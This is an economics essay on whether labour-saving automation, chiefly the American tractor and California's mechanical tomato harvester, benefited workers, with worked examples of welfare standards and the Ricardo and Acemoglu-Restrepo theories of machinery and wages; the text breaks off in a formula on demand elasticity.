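# Has Automation That Displaced Workers Been Good for People? The Tractor and Other Historical Cases

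## The claim that automation has been good for people, and the terms it uses

In 1910 about a third of American workers worked on farms. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) cites that year's census count of 12.1 million farm workers in a workforce of 38 million, and puts the share at a tenth by 1954. *The 20th Century Transformation of U.S. Agriculture and Farm Policy* (Dimitri, Effland and Conklin, 2005) gives 1.9 per cent for 2000. Farmers owned roughly a thousand petrol tractors in 1910 and 4.7 million in 1960, and over those fifty years they gave up most of their horses and mules.

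In the United States, output per person, after inflation, doubled between 1910 and 1954, and the number of people in jobs rose from about 39 million in 1910 to about 130 million in 2000. The kinds of jobs also changed. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Proportional employment in occupational categories, 1910 and 2000*, farmers and farm labourers fell from 33 per cent of employment to just over 1 per cent, while professional and technical workers rose from 4.4 to 23.3 per cent and clerical workers from 5.2 to 17.4 per cent.

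This record is a large part of why many people think labour-saving technology has been good for humanity. Labour-saving technology here means any machine or method that lets people produce the same output with fewer hours of work, and automation is the everyday word for using it.

These shares alone don't show how many people machines pushed out, because they fall both when farm work shrinks and when everything else grows. *Unpacking the Agricultural Black Box* (Pardey and Alston 2021) dates the peak of the farm population to 1916, at 32.5 million people, or 31.9 per cent of Americans. If that number had never changed, farm people would still have made up only about a tenth of the population by 2017. The actual figure was 4.5 million, or 1.39 per cent, so a great many people did leave.

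### How people state the claim

The claim has narrower and broader versions. Quartz's *Every automation wave in history created more jobs than it destroyed* makes it about the number of jobs, and its first example is the American farm. Barr (2026), in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, speaking as a governor of the US central bank, granted that new technologies create losers in the short run but said that in the longer run innovation brings "broadly shared increases in productivity and living standards". *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, cites agriculture's fall from 43 per cent of employment in 1860 to 1.2 per cent in 2015 as a precedent for what AI might do. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, makes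 the broadest claim, that technology makes lives better.

These are different claims. A country could gain jobs while pay fell, or grow richer with fewer people working.

The economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023) complain in *The Past and Future of Work* that popular books on automation rush through the history. These books usually describe centuries of poverty, then a burst of British inventions, followed by cheaper goods and new kinds of work, with most people better off by the mid-nineteenth century. They seldom discuss what happened to the workers who lost their jobs, or to their families.

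Word choice matters too. White, in a short history of the tractor, writes that mechanisation "freed up" millions of farm operators, family workers and hands. The phrase suits a man who left for a better-paid job in Detroit. It suits a tenant rather less well if he had to go because his landlord bought a tractor. (White does also mention the sadness of families who gave up the farm.)

Set out in full, the argument needs five premises:

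1. The machines raised output a great deal.
2. The people whom the machines displaced, or their children, found other work.
3. The gains reached ordinary people, and not just the owners of land and machinery.
4. People took part of the gain as leisure and retirement.
5. The losses were smaller than the gains.

Each of these premises could be false while the others were true, so the sections below test each one separately. Some look weaker than others even before the evidence. The words "or their children" make the second premise much easier to satisfy, because a farmhand of fifty who never works steadily again counts as a success if his son becomes a machinist. The premise about leisure is not strictly necessary, since a country could gain without anyone working less. Leisure still affects the total, though, and whether it adds or subtracts is open to dispute. A man who stops work at sixty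 because he has savings has gained something, but he probably hasn't if he stops because nobody will hire him.

The conclusion depends mainly on the last premise. Defending that premise requires weighing some people's losses against other people's gains, and economists have long disagreed about how to do this. Applying the argument to AI requires a further premise, that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter.

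### The cases

The evidence comes from a few episodes. The table lists the main ones, with worker numbers from Steckel and White for farms and from Schneider and Vipond for spinning and bootmaking.

| Work that machines took over | Place | When the machines spread | Workers concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning by hand | Britain | Late eighteenth century onward | Up to 20% of women and children |
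| Weaving on handlooms | Britain | First half of the nineteenth century | Handloom weavers, many working at home |
| Bootmaking by hand | Britain | Second half of the nineteenth century | About 150,000 jobs |
| Connecting telephone calls | United States | Early twentieth century onward | Switchboard operators, mostly young women |
| Farm work with horses and mules | United States | 1910s to about 1960 | 12.1 million farm workers in 1910; the equivalent of 6.0 million full-time workers in 1954 |
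| Picking cotton by hand | United States, mainly the South | After the Second World War | Field hands and tenant families |

The numbers do not all measure the same thing. Few comprehensive records of occupations survive from before the middle of the nineteenth century, so the figure for spinning is a rough share. The farm figure for 1954 is an estimate in full-time equivalents. About 9.6 million people did some farm work that year, and almost half of the farm operators also held a paid job elsewhere. The drop from 12.1 to 6.0 million includes everyone who left farm work for any reason, not only those who lost their livelihoods to the tractor.

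### Three questions that people run together

An argument over whether the tractor was good for people can be about the machine, the people who lost work to it, or how farmers and governments introduced it, and the answer may differ for each.

Asking whether the technology was good means comparing the country with tractors to the same country without them. The comparison includes everyone affected, including the people who ate cheaper food, the farmers who no longer walked behind a plough, and the farmhands who were no longer needed.

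Someone can think the tractor was good and still think the displacement was bad, if they believe that cheap food was worth having and that the lost farm jobs were a harm that came with it. Many economists would not separate the two, because a worker who leaves a farm can produce something else, which makes the movement off the land itself a source of the gain. Those who have estimated the tractor's value count it that way. Their reasoning depends on the worker finding something else to produce.

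A further question is whether people introduced automation in the best way available. This compares two countries that both have tractors, but in one of them the change may come more slowly, or tenants may get a payment when they leave, or a fifteen-year-old may get schooling for a different trade. Proof that the tractor made America richer would not show that anyone had to leave with nothing. Schneider and Vipond stress that individuals and institutions have repeatedly shaped how new technology affected workers, sometimes by blocking it. When William Lee sought a patent for his knitting frame in 1589, Elizabeth I is supposed to have answered that it would make beggars of her poor subjects by depriving them of employment. Her worry about the knitters was reasonable, but a ban is a crude way to act on it because it also gives up the cheap stockings. Barr says AI's effect on workers will likewise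 depend on how society handles the transition, and he adds that the record of helping workers through such changes is not encouraging.

### The basic terms

*Displacement* is the loss of a worker's job or task because a machine now does it. It does not include leaving for a better job. Suppose two brothers leave an Iowa farm in 1946, one because their father's new tractor has left him with nothing to do, the other because a factory in Chicago pays twice as much. The farm workforce falls by two, but only the first brother was displaced.

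An *incumbent* is a person already in the occupation when the machine arrives. An *entrant* is a young person who would have gone into the occupation had the machine not arrived. The two can fare very differently. An incumbent of forty-five may have skills that have lost their value and a house in a town with no other employer. A girl of fourteen who would have become a telephone operator takes some other job, better or worse, and is not on any list of dismissed workers because she never lost a job.

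*Technological unemployment* is joblessness caused by labour-saving technology, however long it lasts. Much of the public argument is about the permanent kind, in which the economy as a whole runs short of work for people, but the brief kind can still do a family serious harm. Schneider and Vipond point out that many economists now prefer to speak of "labour displacement". It helps to keep the two terms apart, because a worker who loses a job to a machine has been displaced but may find another job soon enough to avoid unemployment.

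The *real wage* is the wage measured by what it buys. If pay and all prices double, the real wage is unchanged. If prices fall while pay stays the same, the real wage rises. A clerk who earns $20 a week and spends $8 of it on food has $2 more for other things if food becomes a quarter cheaper. The tractor could benefit people who didn't work on farms in this way.

A *counterfactual* is the estimated or imagined state of the world without the technology. It differs from the past because other things changed too. Between 1910 and 1954 the United States went through two world wars and the Depression, and its farmers took up hybrid seed and chemical fertiliser, so comparing 1954 with 1910 doesn't isolate the effect of the tractor. Steckel and White handle this with a thought experiment in which an outside agent buys every tractor and self-propelled harvester in America in 1954 at its current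 value, then removes the machines and all knowledge of how to build them. The farmers spend the money on horses and mules but keep the new crops and better seed. Steckel and White then ask how much poorer the country would have been.

The answer depends on what the counterfactual assumes. If mechanisation caused part of the improvement in yields, then assuming that farmers would have had the same yields without tractors understates the tractor's value. If farmers without tractors would have found a cheaper way of working with horses than they had in 1910, the calculation overstates it. Every counterfactual involves choices like these, and they are worth asking about whenever someone offers a single number for what a machine was worth.

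### How researchers follow workers and isolate a machine's effect

Until recently, historians mostly had totals, such as the number of farm labourers in a county at each census. When a total fell, it could not show whether the missing labourers had become mechanics, moved to California or died. *Linked census data* can show this, because researchers look for each person from one census in a later one by name, age and birthplace.

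In an invented example, a census taker in 1930 lists Amos Tillery, 24, born in Kansas, as a farm labourer. A researcher searches the 1940 census for an Amos Tillery born in Kansas and aged about 34, allowing a year or two either way because people misreport their ages. If exactly one man fits, the researcher links the two records and learns that Tillery now repairs trucks in Wichita, and what he earns. If three men fit, the researcher usually leaves Tillery out of the study. Computers can apply the same procedure to the digitised records of millions of people.

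The method loses people with common names and people who died or left the country. Women who took a husband's surname are also hard to trace, which is a problem because so many of the workers in question were women employed as spinners or telephone operators. False matches can also add changes of occupation that never happened, for example if the man in Wichita is really a different Amos Tillery.

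Tracking what happens to people does not establish the cause. If counties with many tractors lost many farmhands, the tractors may have displaced the farmhands. Or the farmhands may have left for wages at nearby factories, and farmers may have bought tractors because they could no longer find help.

An *instrumental variable* is a way round this. It is a factor that shifts adoption of the machine but affects workers in no other way. Imagine that a tractor company draws lots to decide which counties get a dealer first. Some years later the counties that won have 30 tractors and 94 hired hands for every 100 farms, and the counties that lost have 10 tractors and 100 hands. Chance alone separated the two groups, so the nearby factories ought to be spread evenly between them. The effect of a tractor is then the difference in hands divided by the difference in tractors:

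(94 − 100) ÷ (30 − 10) = −0.3

Ten more tractors meant three fewer hands.

Companies rarely adopt machines at random, so researchers look for a factor in nature or history that influenced adoption much as a lottery would, such as terrain or the crop a district already grew. This factor, called an instrument, must affect workers only through automation, which is hard to establish. Level ground suits tractors, but it also suits railways and factories. If those drew workers off farms, researchers would wrongly attribute their leaving to the tractor. No statistical test can fully rule this out, so researchers have to argue for each instrument case by case, and the estimate is only as credible as that argument.

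Even with a good instrument, a study of this kind compares places that got more machines with places that got fewer, so it misses benefits that reach both equally. If tractors made bread cheaper in every county at once, for example, the comparison would not show it. Such estimates are therefore much better at finding local losses than national benefits.

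## What "net positive" means when some people gain and others lose

Even perfect measurement of the gains and losses would not settle how to weigh one person's cheaper groceries against another's lost job. Economists have several standards for this, and a machine can meet one but not another.

In a hypothetical case, a new machine makes a food cheaper. Over a year, it saves 1,000 consumers $100 each and costs 20 workers $3,000 each in wages, so the consumers gain $100,000 in total and the workers lose $60,000.

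### Four standards

Under the *Pareto standard*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, a change is an improvement only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. The machine fails because it leaves 20 people worse off, and it would fail even if it left only one worse off. Hardly any labour-saving machine could pass. The standard is attractive because it doesn't require weighing one person's happiness against another's.

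The *Kaldor-Hicks standard*, or compensation test, is much easier to meet. A change passes if the winners could pay the losers in full and still come out ahead. Here each consumer could pay $60, which would cover the workers' $60,000 loss, and keep $40. The machine passes whether or not any consumer actually pays. Most estimates of what a technology was worth to a country, including the social savings of the tractor, are totals of this kind.

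A stricter version requires the winners to actually compensate the losers. If the government collects $60 from each consumer and gives it to the workers, nobody has lost, and the machine and the payment together meet even the Pareto standard. Someone who holds this view would accept the machine as long as the workers are compensated.

The last standard is total wellbeing, on the assumption that a dollar means more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common way to express this is *logarithmic utility*, in which wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income and a 10 per cent pay cut hurts everyone equally, whatever they earn. A dollar then counts two and a half times as much to someone on $20,000 as to someone on $50,000. Suppose that the consumers earn $50,000 each and the workers $20,000:

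Consumers: 1,000 × ln(50,100 ÷ 50,000) = +2.00

Workers: 20 × ln(17,000 ÷ 20,000) = −3.25

The total is −1.25, so the machine fails, although it added $40,000 to the community's income. If the workers also earned $50,000, their loss would shrink to 1.24 and the machine would pass. It passes when the workers' income is above about $31,600.

| Standard (consumers earn $50,000) | Workers earn $20,000, no payment | Workers earn $50,000, no payment | Each consumer pays the workers $60 |
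|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody loses (Pareto) | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Winners could pay (Kaldor-Hicks) | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Winners do pay | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Total logarithmic utility | Fails (−1.25) | Passes (+0.76) | Passes (+0.80) |

Weighting by income doesn't always favour the workers. If the consumers lived on $20,000 too, their gain would be worth 4.99 and the machine would pass easily. This matters for farm machinery, because poor families spend a large share of their money on food.

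### The payment that nobody makes

The compensation test came out of an argument about whether one person's wellbeing can be compared with another's. The Cambridge economist A. C. Pigou and others had reasoned that a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total wellbeing. Lionel Robbins objected in the 1930s that nobody can measure one person's satisfaction against another's. The Mises Institute's *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* summarises him as arguing that such comparisons involve ethical judgments.

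Robbins's objection applied to trade policy as well as progressive taxes. Britain repealed the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain, in 1846, which made bread cheaper and cost landlords money. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that economists could call the repeal a net gain only if they treated everyone affected as equal in some sense. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 that they didn't need this assumption. He argued that if the government could fully compensate the landlords and still leave everyone else better off, the repeal had increased the total available to share. He considered whether to actually pay the landlords a political question, on which economists had no special authority. John Hicks took up the idea the same year.

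The problem is that the losers gain nothing from a payment that nobody makes. A picker who has lost $3,000 is still $3,000 poorer, even if each consumer could have sent $60. Amartya Sen later pointed out that the test is unnecessary if the winners do pay, because then nobody has lost. If they don't pay, it is hard to see why the losers should be reassured that the winners could have afforded to.

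Kaldor's defenders can answer that the test measures only the size of the gain, and that governments can deal with its distribution through taxes and benefits. That is reasonable where governments do so, but a bigger total doesn't by itself show that people are better off. Anyone who concludes that they are from the dollar total alone is already weighing some people's gains against other people's losses, by counting every dollar the same whoever gets it. Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends making such comparisons openly, arguing that questions of distribution cannot be settled without them. I think they are hard to avoid when judging automation.

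Hicks gave a better reply in 1941. He argued that if a society makes many changes that pass the test, a person who loses from one will probably gain from others, and after long enough nearly everyone should be ahead. But this works only if the losses are spread across different people. *The Farm Workers' Next Battle* (The Nation, 1978), which set out the case of the United Farm Workers, a California union, described machines taking over cotton, sugar beets and almonds before they reached tomatoes. About 100,000 people had worked in the state's cotton fields, and by 1964 machines harvested 97 per cent of the crop. Farm workers could lose repeatedly while the savings went mainly to other people.

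The test can also give different answers depending on whether the workers have a right to their jobs or must pay to protect them. Suppose each of the 20 workers would demand at least $6,000 to give up their job but could raise only $3,000 to keep the machine out. The machine fails Kaldor's version of the test because the consumers' $100,000 would not cover the $120,000 the workers want. Under Hicks's version, the machine passes if the losers could not pay the winners enough to go without it. The workers could offer only $60,000, so it passes. Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that the test can even approve a change and then approve undoing it, because the change alters who has money and therefore what people will pay.

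### The California tomato harvester

The best-known attempt to apply the compensation test to a labour-saving farm machine concerns canning tomatoes. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California developed a mechanical harvester and a tomato tough enough to survive it. In 1965, an acre took about 61 hours of work with a machine crew and 113 hours by hand. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* reports that 25 machines picked 0.5 per cent of the state's crop in 1961. The machines' share rose from 20 to 70 per cent between 1965 and 1966, and reached 99.9 per cent by 1970.

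In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (1970), Schmitz and Seckler compared the savings from the cheaper harvest with public and private spending on research and development. They estimated the gross return to society at around 1,000 per cent, and found that the net return was still highly favourable after they subtracted an assumed payment to the displaced workers for lost wages.

Ruttan (1980), in *Agricultural Research and the Future of American Agriculture*, reported results as an internal rate of return, the yearly interest rate the money spent would have had to earn to match the benefits. This measure accounts for the delay between spending and benefits, which is one reason the figures are so much lower than 1,000 per cent.

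| Assumption about displaced workers | Annual internal rate of return |
|---|---|
| No compensation | 37–46% |
| Compensation for half of lost earnings | 16–28% |

Ruttan thought a return of 10 to 15 per cent above inflation was usually enough to attract investment, and the harvester's return was higher than that even with half of the lost earnings paid. But the compensation test requires payment in full. Paying half lowered the rate of return by about 20 percentage points, and paying the rest would have lowered it much further, perhaps putting the lower estimate below Ruttan's benchmark. Half may still be a fair allowance if many pickers soon found other work, but hardly anyone tracked them to find out.

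No one compensated the pickers. Schmitz and Seckler's explanation was that the pickers had no organisation to demand it for them. They called for policies to spread the benefits and costs of new technology more fairly. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*, an article in the agricultural economics magazine *Choices*, adds that in most cases nobody identified the losers, and that the harvester's overall effect on farm labour is unknown because canneries and other stages of production took on more workers at the same time.

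*Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting*, a 1987 paper by Kim, Schaible and colleagues, revised earlier estimates of the gains. Those estimates had assumed full competition, but a few canning companies bought most of the crop and could hold down what they paid growers. The estimates therefore credited consumers with money that the canners kept, overstating consumers' gains by about a quarter. The corrected gains for 1960 to 1977 were $297 million to $733 million for consumers, and about $70 million to $197 million each for growers and for canners. These figures leave out displaced workers' losses.

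The range is wide mostly because it covers different assumptions about what hand labour would have cost without the machines. At the low end, growers could have hired all the pickers they needed at the wages of the time, while at the high end, hand labour would have cost them twice as much. If that extra cost had gone into wages, the people who would have done the picking lost the most under the same assumption that makes the harvester most valuable to consumers.

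Who those people were is disputed. Martin (1985), in *Western Farm Labor Issues*, put the harvest workforce at 44,000 in 1963 and about 8,000 in 1983, while output more than doubled. More than 85 per cent of the 1963 workers were braceros, Mexican men admitted under a government programme for seasonal farm work that ended in 1964. Many of them would have lost these jobs without any machine. By 1985 more Americans worked in the harvest than in 1963, mostly Mexican-American women and their children sorting tomatoes on the harvesters, so Martin thought one could argue that the machine had created jobs for American workers. That is a fair point about Americans, but it leaves out how the men who went back to Mexico fared. Whether their losses should be counted depends on whose welfare is being measured.

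### The dispute over public money

According to The Nation, the state's general fund paid for 69.5 per cent of the university's mechanisation research in 1975–76, while the farm industry paid for 6.5 per cent. This gives the workers a stronger claim than they would have against a private inventor, because the state used public money, including some of their own taxes, to develop the machines that replaced them.

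In 1978 the union told the university's governing board that it did not oppose mechanisation but wanted matching programmes for the people losing work. The university's vice president for agriculture answered that it was not the university's role to "compensate losers". A year earlier Art Torres, a state legislator, had introduced a bill to tax those who profited from farm machines and pay the displaced workers, much like the $60 charge in the invented case, but a committee defeated it.

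In 1979 a group of small farmers' advocates and farm workers sued over the research. Martin lists their charges: it displaced workers, drove out small farms, raised prices, damaged rural towns and weakened unions. He found the evidence for all of them weak. The number of tomato farms fell by 36 per cent between 1959 and 1978, but it had fallen by 63 per cent between 1945 and 1964, mostly before the harvester. The Nation had argued that consumers gained nothing, since the price of canned tomatoes had risen by 111 per cent since 1964 and that of food in general by 90 per cent. Martin answered that Americans had taken to pizza and pasta and nearly doubled their consumption of processed tomatoes. Rising demand can push up a price even as a machine holds it down, so the comparison with other foods doesn't show whether consumers gained.

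In 1987 a county judge ruled for the plaintiffs and ordered the university to revise its programme so that small farmers came first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*. The California Court of Appeal reversed him in *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California* (1989). It held that the federal law funding part of the research did not require the university to screen projects for their effect on any group. It also noted that the trial court had never found that the research harmed anyone, so the courts left the economic question undecided.

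### What income leaves out, and for how long to count

All the figures so far are in dollars, so they leave out some of the largest effects a machine can have on a person, including some benefits. Martin mentions that farms replaced field boxes weighing 30 to 70 pounds, which workers lifted by hand, with bulk bins and forklifts. A worker who kept her job and her wage would show no gain in the income figures, though she might have less back pain. Choices (2004) describes a strawberry machine that took over part of the harvester's job and left people the work that needs eyes and judgment.

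Income statistics also leave out some of what displaced workers lost. The union argued that workers who lose their jobs to machines lose dignity too, and it cited testimony to Congress linking higher unemployment to suicide, heart disease and infant deaths. Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* cites the Berkeley economist William Metzler, who found that mechanisation shortened farm workers' working year and that welfare had become a regular part of the year for many families. Welfare payments can replace some of the income that the statistics measure, but they don't restore the standing that came with earning it.

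Effects on communities are harder to establish. The plaintiffs in the California suit relied on a 1940s comparison of two towns, one among small farms and the other among large ones. The small-farm town had less inequality and more kinds of businesses. But a later re-analysis, which Martin cites, found that the towns also differed in water, soil and transport, so farm size may not have been the cause.

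The number of years counted can matter as much as which gains and losses are included. In the invented case with workers on $20,000, suppose that the workers' losses last ten years and the consumers' savings are permanent. In logarithmic terms, the running total is still negative after ten years and turns positive only in the seventeenth year. If each year counts 5 per cent less than the one before, it turns positive in the twenty-first. In either case, a worker who was 45 when the machine arrived would be in her sixties by then, and some of the consumers whose savings made the total positive would not have been born when she lost her job.

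Ruttan notes that research-return estimates like those for the harvester assume the benefits of past research continue indefinitely. Displaced workers' losses end when they find equally good work, retire or die. If we count enough later generations, almost any lasting saving will outweigh a temporary loss, however severe. I see no good reason to ignore people merely because they are born later, but their gains don't compensate the displaced workers. We can include those gains when judging whether automation was good for humanity, but not when judging whether it was good for the people who lived through it.

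### Good overall, but too fast

The usual argument for introducing a useful machine more slowly is that delay is kinder to the people the machine would hurt, though it leaves everyone else somewhat worse off. Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue in *Inefficient Automation* that automation can be too fast even by the standards of a government with no interest in equality.

In their model, firms automate a worker's occupation and her wage falls. She has to wait for a chance to move to another occupation, may spend time unemployed or retraining, and is less productive in the new work because some of her skills don't transfer. Her income should recover later, but she can't borrow enough in the meantime, so money now is worth far more to her than money later.

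Firms choose how much to automate by comparing costs and profits over time at the market interest rate. Suppose delaying some machines would leave the economy with $1,000 more this year and $1,100 less next year. At 5 per cent interest, $1,000 today is worth $1,050 next year, so a firm wouldn't delay. A displaced worker might gladly give up $1,200 next year to have $1,000 now, so she would prefer the delay if both changes fell on her wages. Firms don't take this into account because the financial strain on her household doesn't affect their profits.

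In their basic model, Beraja and Zorzi prove that combining a tax on automation with help for workers changing jobs can make displaced workers better off without making others worse off, which meets the Pareto standard. The tax applies only while workers are moving between occupations, not in the long run.

They then fitted a fuller version to American data, including the movement of wages by occupation since 1980. In it the best policy lengthens the time that half of the automation takes from 16 years to 22. The tax starts at about 5 per cent, rises to 7 per cent over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. The effects on welfare, measured as an equivalent change in consumption, are modest:

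| Group | Change in welfare |
|---|---|
| Workers in automated occupations | +0.80% |
| Other workers | −0.19% |
| New generations | −0.08% |
| Overall | +0.20% |

The realistic version of the policy therefore also leaves some people worse off, so it no longer meets the Pareto standard. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. In their 2022 working paper, Beraja and Zorzi estimated the overall gain at 4 per cent, twenty times the figure they later published.

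If the problem is borrowing, an obvious alternative is for the government to lend or give the workers money and not slow automation. Beraja and Zorzi agree that full support would be better if governments could provide it. They calculate that matching the tax's benefit through wage supplements would take about $20,000 for the average worker in an automated occupation, a total far beyond what the United States budgets for its comparable scheme for workers hurt by trade. The taxes to pay for it would also do some damage. Their case for delay therefore depends on governments being unable or unwilling to pay, which the history of the tomato pickers makes easier to believe.

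Slowing automation can also help some workers and hurt others. In Asriyan's (2026) model, automating junior work lowers pay early in a career and raises it later. Fewer people then enter careers that depend on experience, and workers can end up poorer in the long run. But any policy that prevents this hurts workers who are already senior during the transition. They would lose the higher pay, which they get without having first earned the lower junior wage.

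## Why labour-saving machines can raise or lower the demand for workers

Beraja and Zorzi start from a worker whose pay falls when a machine takes over her occupation. Her pay can fall even while workers as a whole do well. A firm that needs fewer people for each unit of output may sell so much more that it hires more people, or its customers may spend what they save on things that other people make. But neither has to happen. David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, changed his position on the question within two years. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not lessen the demand for labour. In 1821 he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, where he wrote that replacing people with machines was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

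Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, suspect that the cotton trade changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. Spinning machines had made yarn so plentiful that many of the spinners who lost work became weavers, but then power looms began to take work from the weavers. Ricardo had rejected a very similar argument to the one he later adopted when John Barton put it to him in 1817, so a new argument probably wasn't the reason he changed his mind.

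### Ricardo's example

Ricardo had previously reasoned that a stocking manufacturer whose machine lets him employ fewer workers still has the capital that used to pay them. Since idle capital earns nothing, he would use it to hire people to make something else. This reasoning fails if he spent that capital on the machine.

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who is both a farmer and a manufacturer has £20,000 of capital, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in the food and other necessities that support his workers. Over a year the workers produce £15,000 of necessities. He sets aside £13,000 for next year's wages and keeps £2,000, a 10 per cent profit. Then one year he has half the workers build a machine.

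| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages paid | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Machine produced | None | £7,500 | None |
| Owner's profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

At the end of the year spent building the machine, the owner is no poorer. The machine, the necessaries and the old buildings are worth £22,000, which is his capital plus the usual profit. But he can pay wages only with the necessaries, and after he has spent his £2,000 profit he has £5,500 of them left. That is 58 per cent less than before, so he has to let most of his workers go. He has no reason to mind, because his profit is still £2,000 and may buy more if the machine makes goods cheaper.

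Ricardo concluded that workers had reason to think machines hurt them, but he didn't want to discourage machinery. His example assumed a sudden invention, whereas he thought real inventions come gradually and mostly affect how owners invest new savings. He argued that cheaper goods would also let owners save more out of the same profit, and that those savings would eventually employ more people than the machine had displaced, though he did not say how long this would take. Banning machines, in his view, would only send capital abroad.

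David Ricardo also described a case in which total output rises but workers still lose. A farmer employs a hundred men and finds that he could produce more by using the food that supports fifty of them to feed horses instead. If he switches, those fifty men have to look for work in manufacturing or as servants, unless his income grows enough to employ them as well as the horses.

### What later economists answered

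The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell accepted half of this. In his lectures of 1901 he argued that displaced workers compete for other jobs and so push wages down. Employers who still use the old methods then find it profitable to hire more people, so the displaced workers find jobs again. He concluded that the country's total output does not fall, even though wages do.

Samuelson (1988) sided with Ricardo in *Mathematical Vindication of Ricardo on Machinery*. Ricardo had assumed that population adjusts until wages just cover subsistence. If a machine lowers the demand for labour, fewer people can live on wages, the population shrinks, and output can fall even while landlords and owners of capital receive more. Samuelson used an example with robots to show that a profitable invention can reduce output even in an efficient economy, which Wicksell had denied. *Professor Samuelson on Sraffa and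 the classical economists* (2007) disputes Samuelson's reading of Ricardo's chapter, arguing that the classical theory allows for unemployment even in normal times.

Wicksell and Samuelson disagree mostly about total output. Both accept that a machine can lower wages. Samuelson's result depends on the population shrinking when pay falls, which did not generally happen in twentieth-century America, so Wicksell's version is probably the better guide there.

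Freni and Salvadori (2016), in *Ricardo on Machinery*, worked out what else has to be true for Ricardo's numbers to hold. In their reconstruction, the machine suits only one grade of land, and the landlords who own that land raise the rent until they have captured the whole gain. The effect on workers then depends on how the landlords spend it. If they buy goods made entirely by hand, every £1.10 they spend pays £1 in wages, so £8,250 of extra rent would replace the lost £7,500 of wages. A smaller gain would leave some people without work, and the same gain might do so too if the landlords spent it on goods that need a lot of equipment to make.

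### Tasks, output and wages

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the most widely used modern version of this argument. They treat production as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines. Making a smartphone, for example, involves designing it, manufacturing the chip, assembling the parts, tracking stock and selling the phone. A technology can affect workers in several ways.

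Labour-saving machines affect the demand for workers in three ways. The first is *displacement*, which means employers need fewer people to produce the same output. The second, the *productivity effect*, works in the opposite direction. The machine lowers costs and prices, so people's incomes buy more, and the extra spending raises demand for workers in tasks that machines can't yet do. The third is *reinstatement*, the creation of new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) argue in *Automation and New Tasks* that these new tasks always raise the demand for labour.

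In the simplest version of the model, firms spend the same amount on every task, so the share of tasks that people do is also the share of income that goes to wages:

wage = labour's share of tasks × output per worker

Suppose people do 80 per cent of the tasks and output per worker is $50,000, so the wage is $40,000. Machines then take over a tenth of people's tasks, and labour's share drops to 72 per cent.

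| | Labour's share of tasks | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 80% | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| Machines that save a lot | 72% | $60,000 | $43,200 |
| Machines that save a little | 72% | $52,500 | $37,800 |
| Machines that save a little, plus new tasks | 76% | $54,000 | $41,040 |

The wage rises only if output per worker goes up by more than about 11 per cent. Even when the wage rises, the owners of the machines gain more. In the second row, the wage rises by 8 per cent, while the owners' income rises by 68 per cent, from $10,000 to $16,800 per worker.

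The third row is an example of *so-so automation*, which replaces workers but saves little money and so adds little to output. Firms still have reason to adopt it, because a machine that does a task for $19 an hour is cheaper than a clerk who costs $20. If the task makes up a tenth of the firm's costs, the machine cuts total costs by half a per cent. A machine that did the task for $4 would cut them by 8 per cent, leaving customers far more to spend elsewhere. The clerk loses the task either way, so a machine that saves little can be worse for workers in general than one that saves a lot.

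Wages can fall even as the average worker produces more, because an employer deciding whether to hire cares about what one more person would add. A fully automatic factory with a single night watchman has enormous output per worker, but a second watchman would add nothing to it. Acemoglu and Johnson point out that output per worker and what an extra worker would add need not move together, and that automation makes them diverge.

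Wages and output per worker do move together under some conditions, for example when doubling every input doubles output and firms can buy as many machines as they like without driving up the price. The outcome in the third row could not then last, because firms would keep adding machines until output per worker had risen enough to restore the wage. This is a good reason to expect average wages to recover eventually from so-so automation if machines stay cheap. But a particular group of workers can still lose their best-paid tasks while the average wage rises.

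New tasks can be slow to appear. Acemoglu and Johnson think they played little part in British industry before the railways of the 1830s and became widespread only after about 1850. The formula also assumes that workers are paid the value of what they add, which is doubtful where they cannot bargain.

*Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) distinguishes new tasks from better tools, though people often describe both as technology that "augments" workers. A better drill lets a worker drill more holes in an hour. If customers don't want many more holes, employers need fewer people to drill them, and the drillers' wages can fall even though no machine has replaced anyone.

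### When cheaper goods create jobs in the same industry

How much more customers buy when the price falls depends on *demand elasticity*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 per cent. In a made-up example, 100 workers each make 100 lamps a week, and the lamps sell for $10 each. A machine then doubles each worker's output, and competition halves the price. If weekly sales rise from 10,000 lamps to 30,000, the industry needs 150 workers. If they rise only to 12,000, it needs 60. The number of jobs stays the same if sales exactly double, which corresponds to an elasticity of one.

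For small changes, where prices fall in step with costs, the rule is:

% change in jobs = (elasticity − 1) × % rise in output per worker

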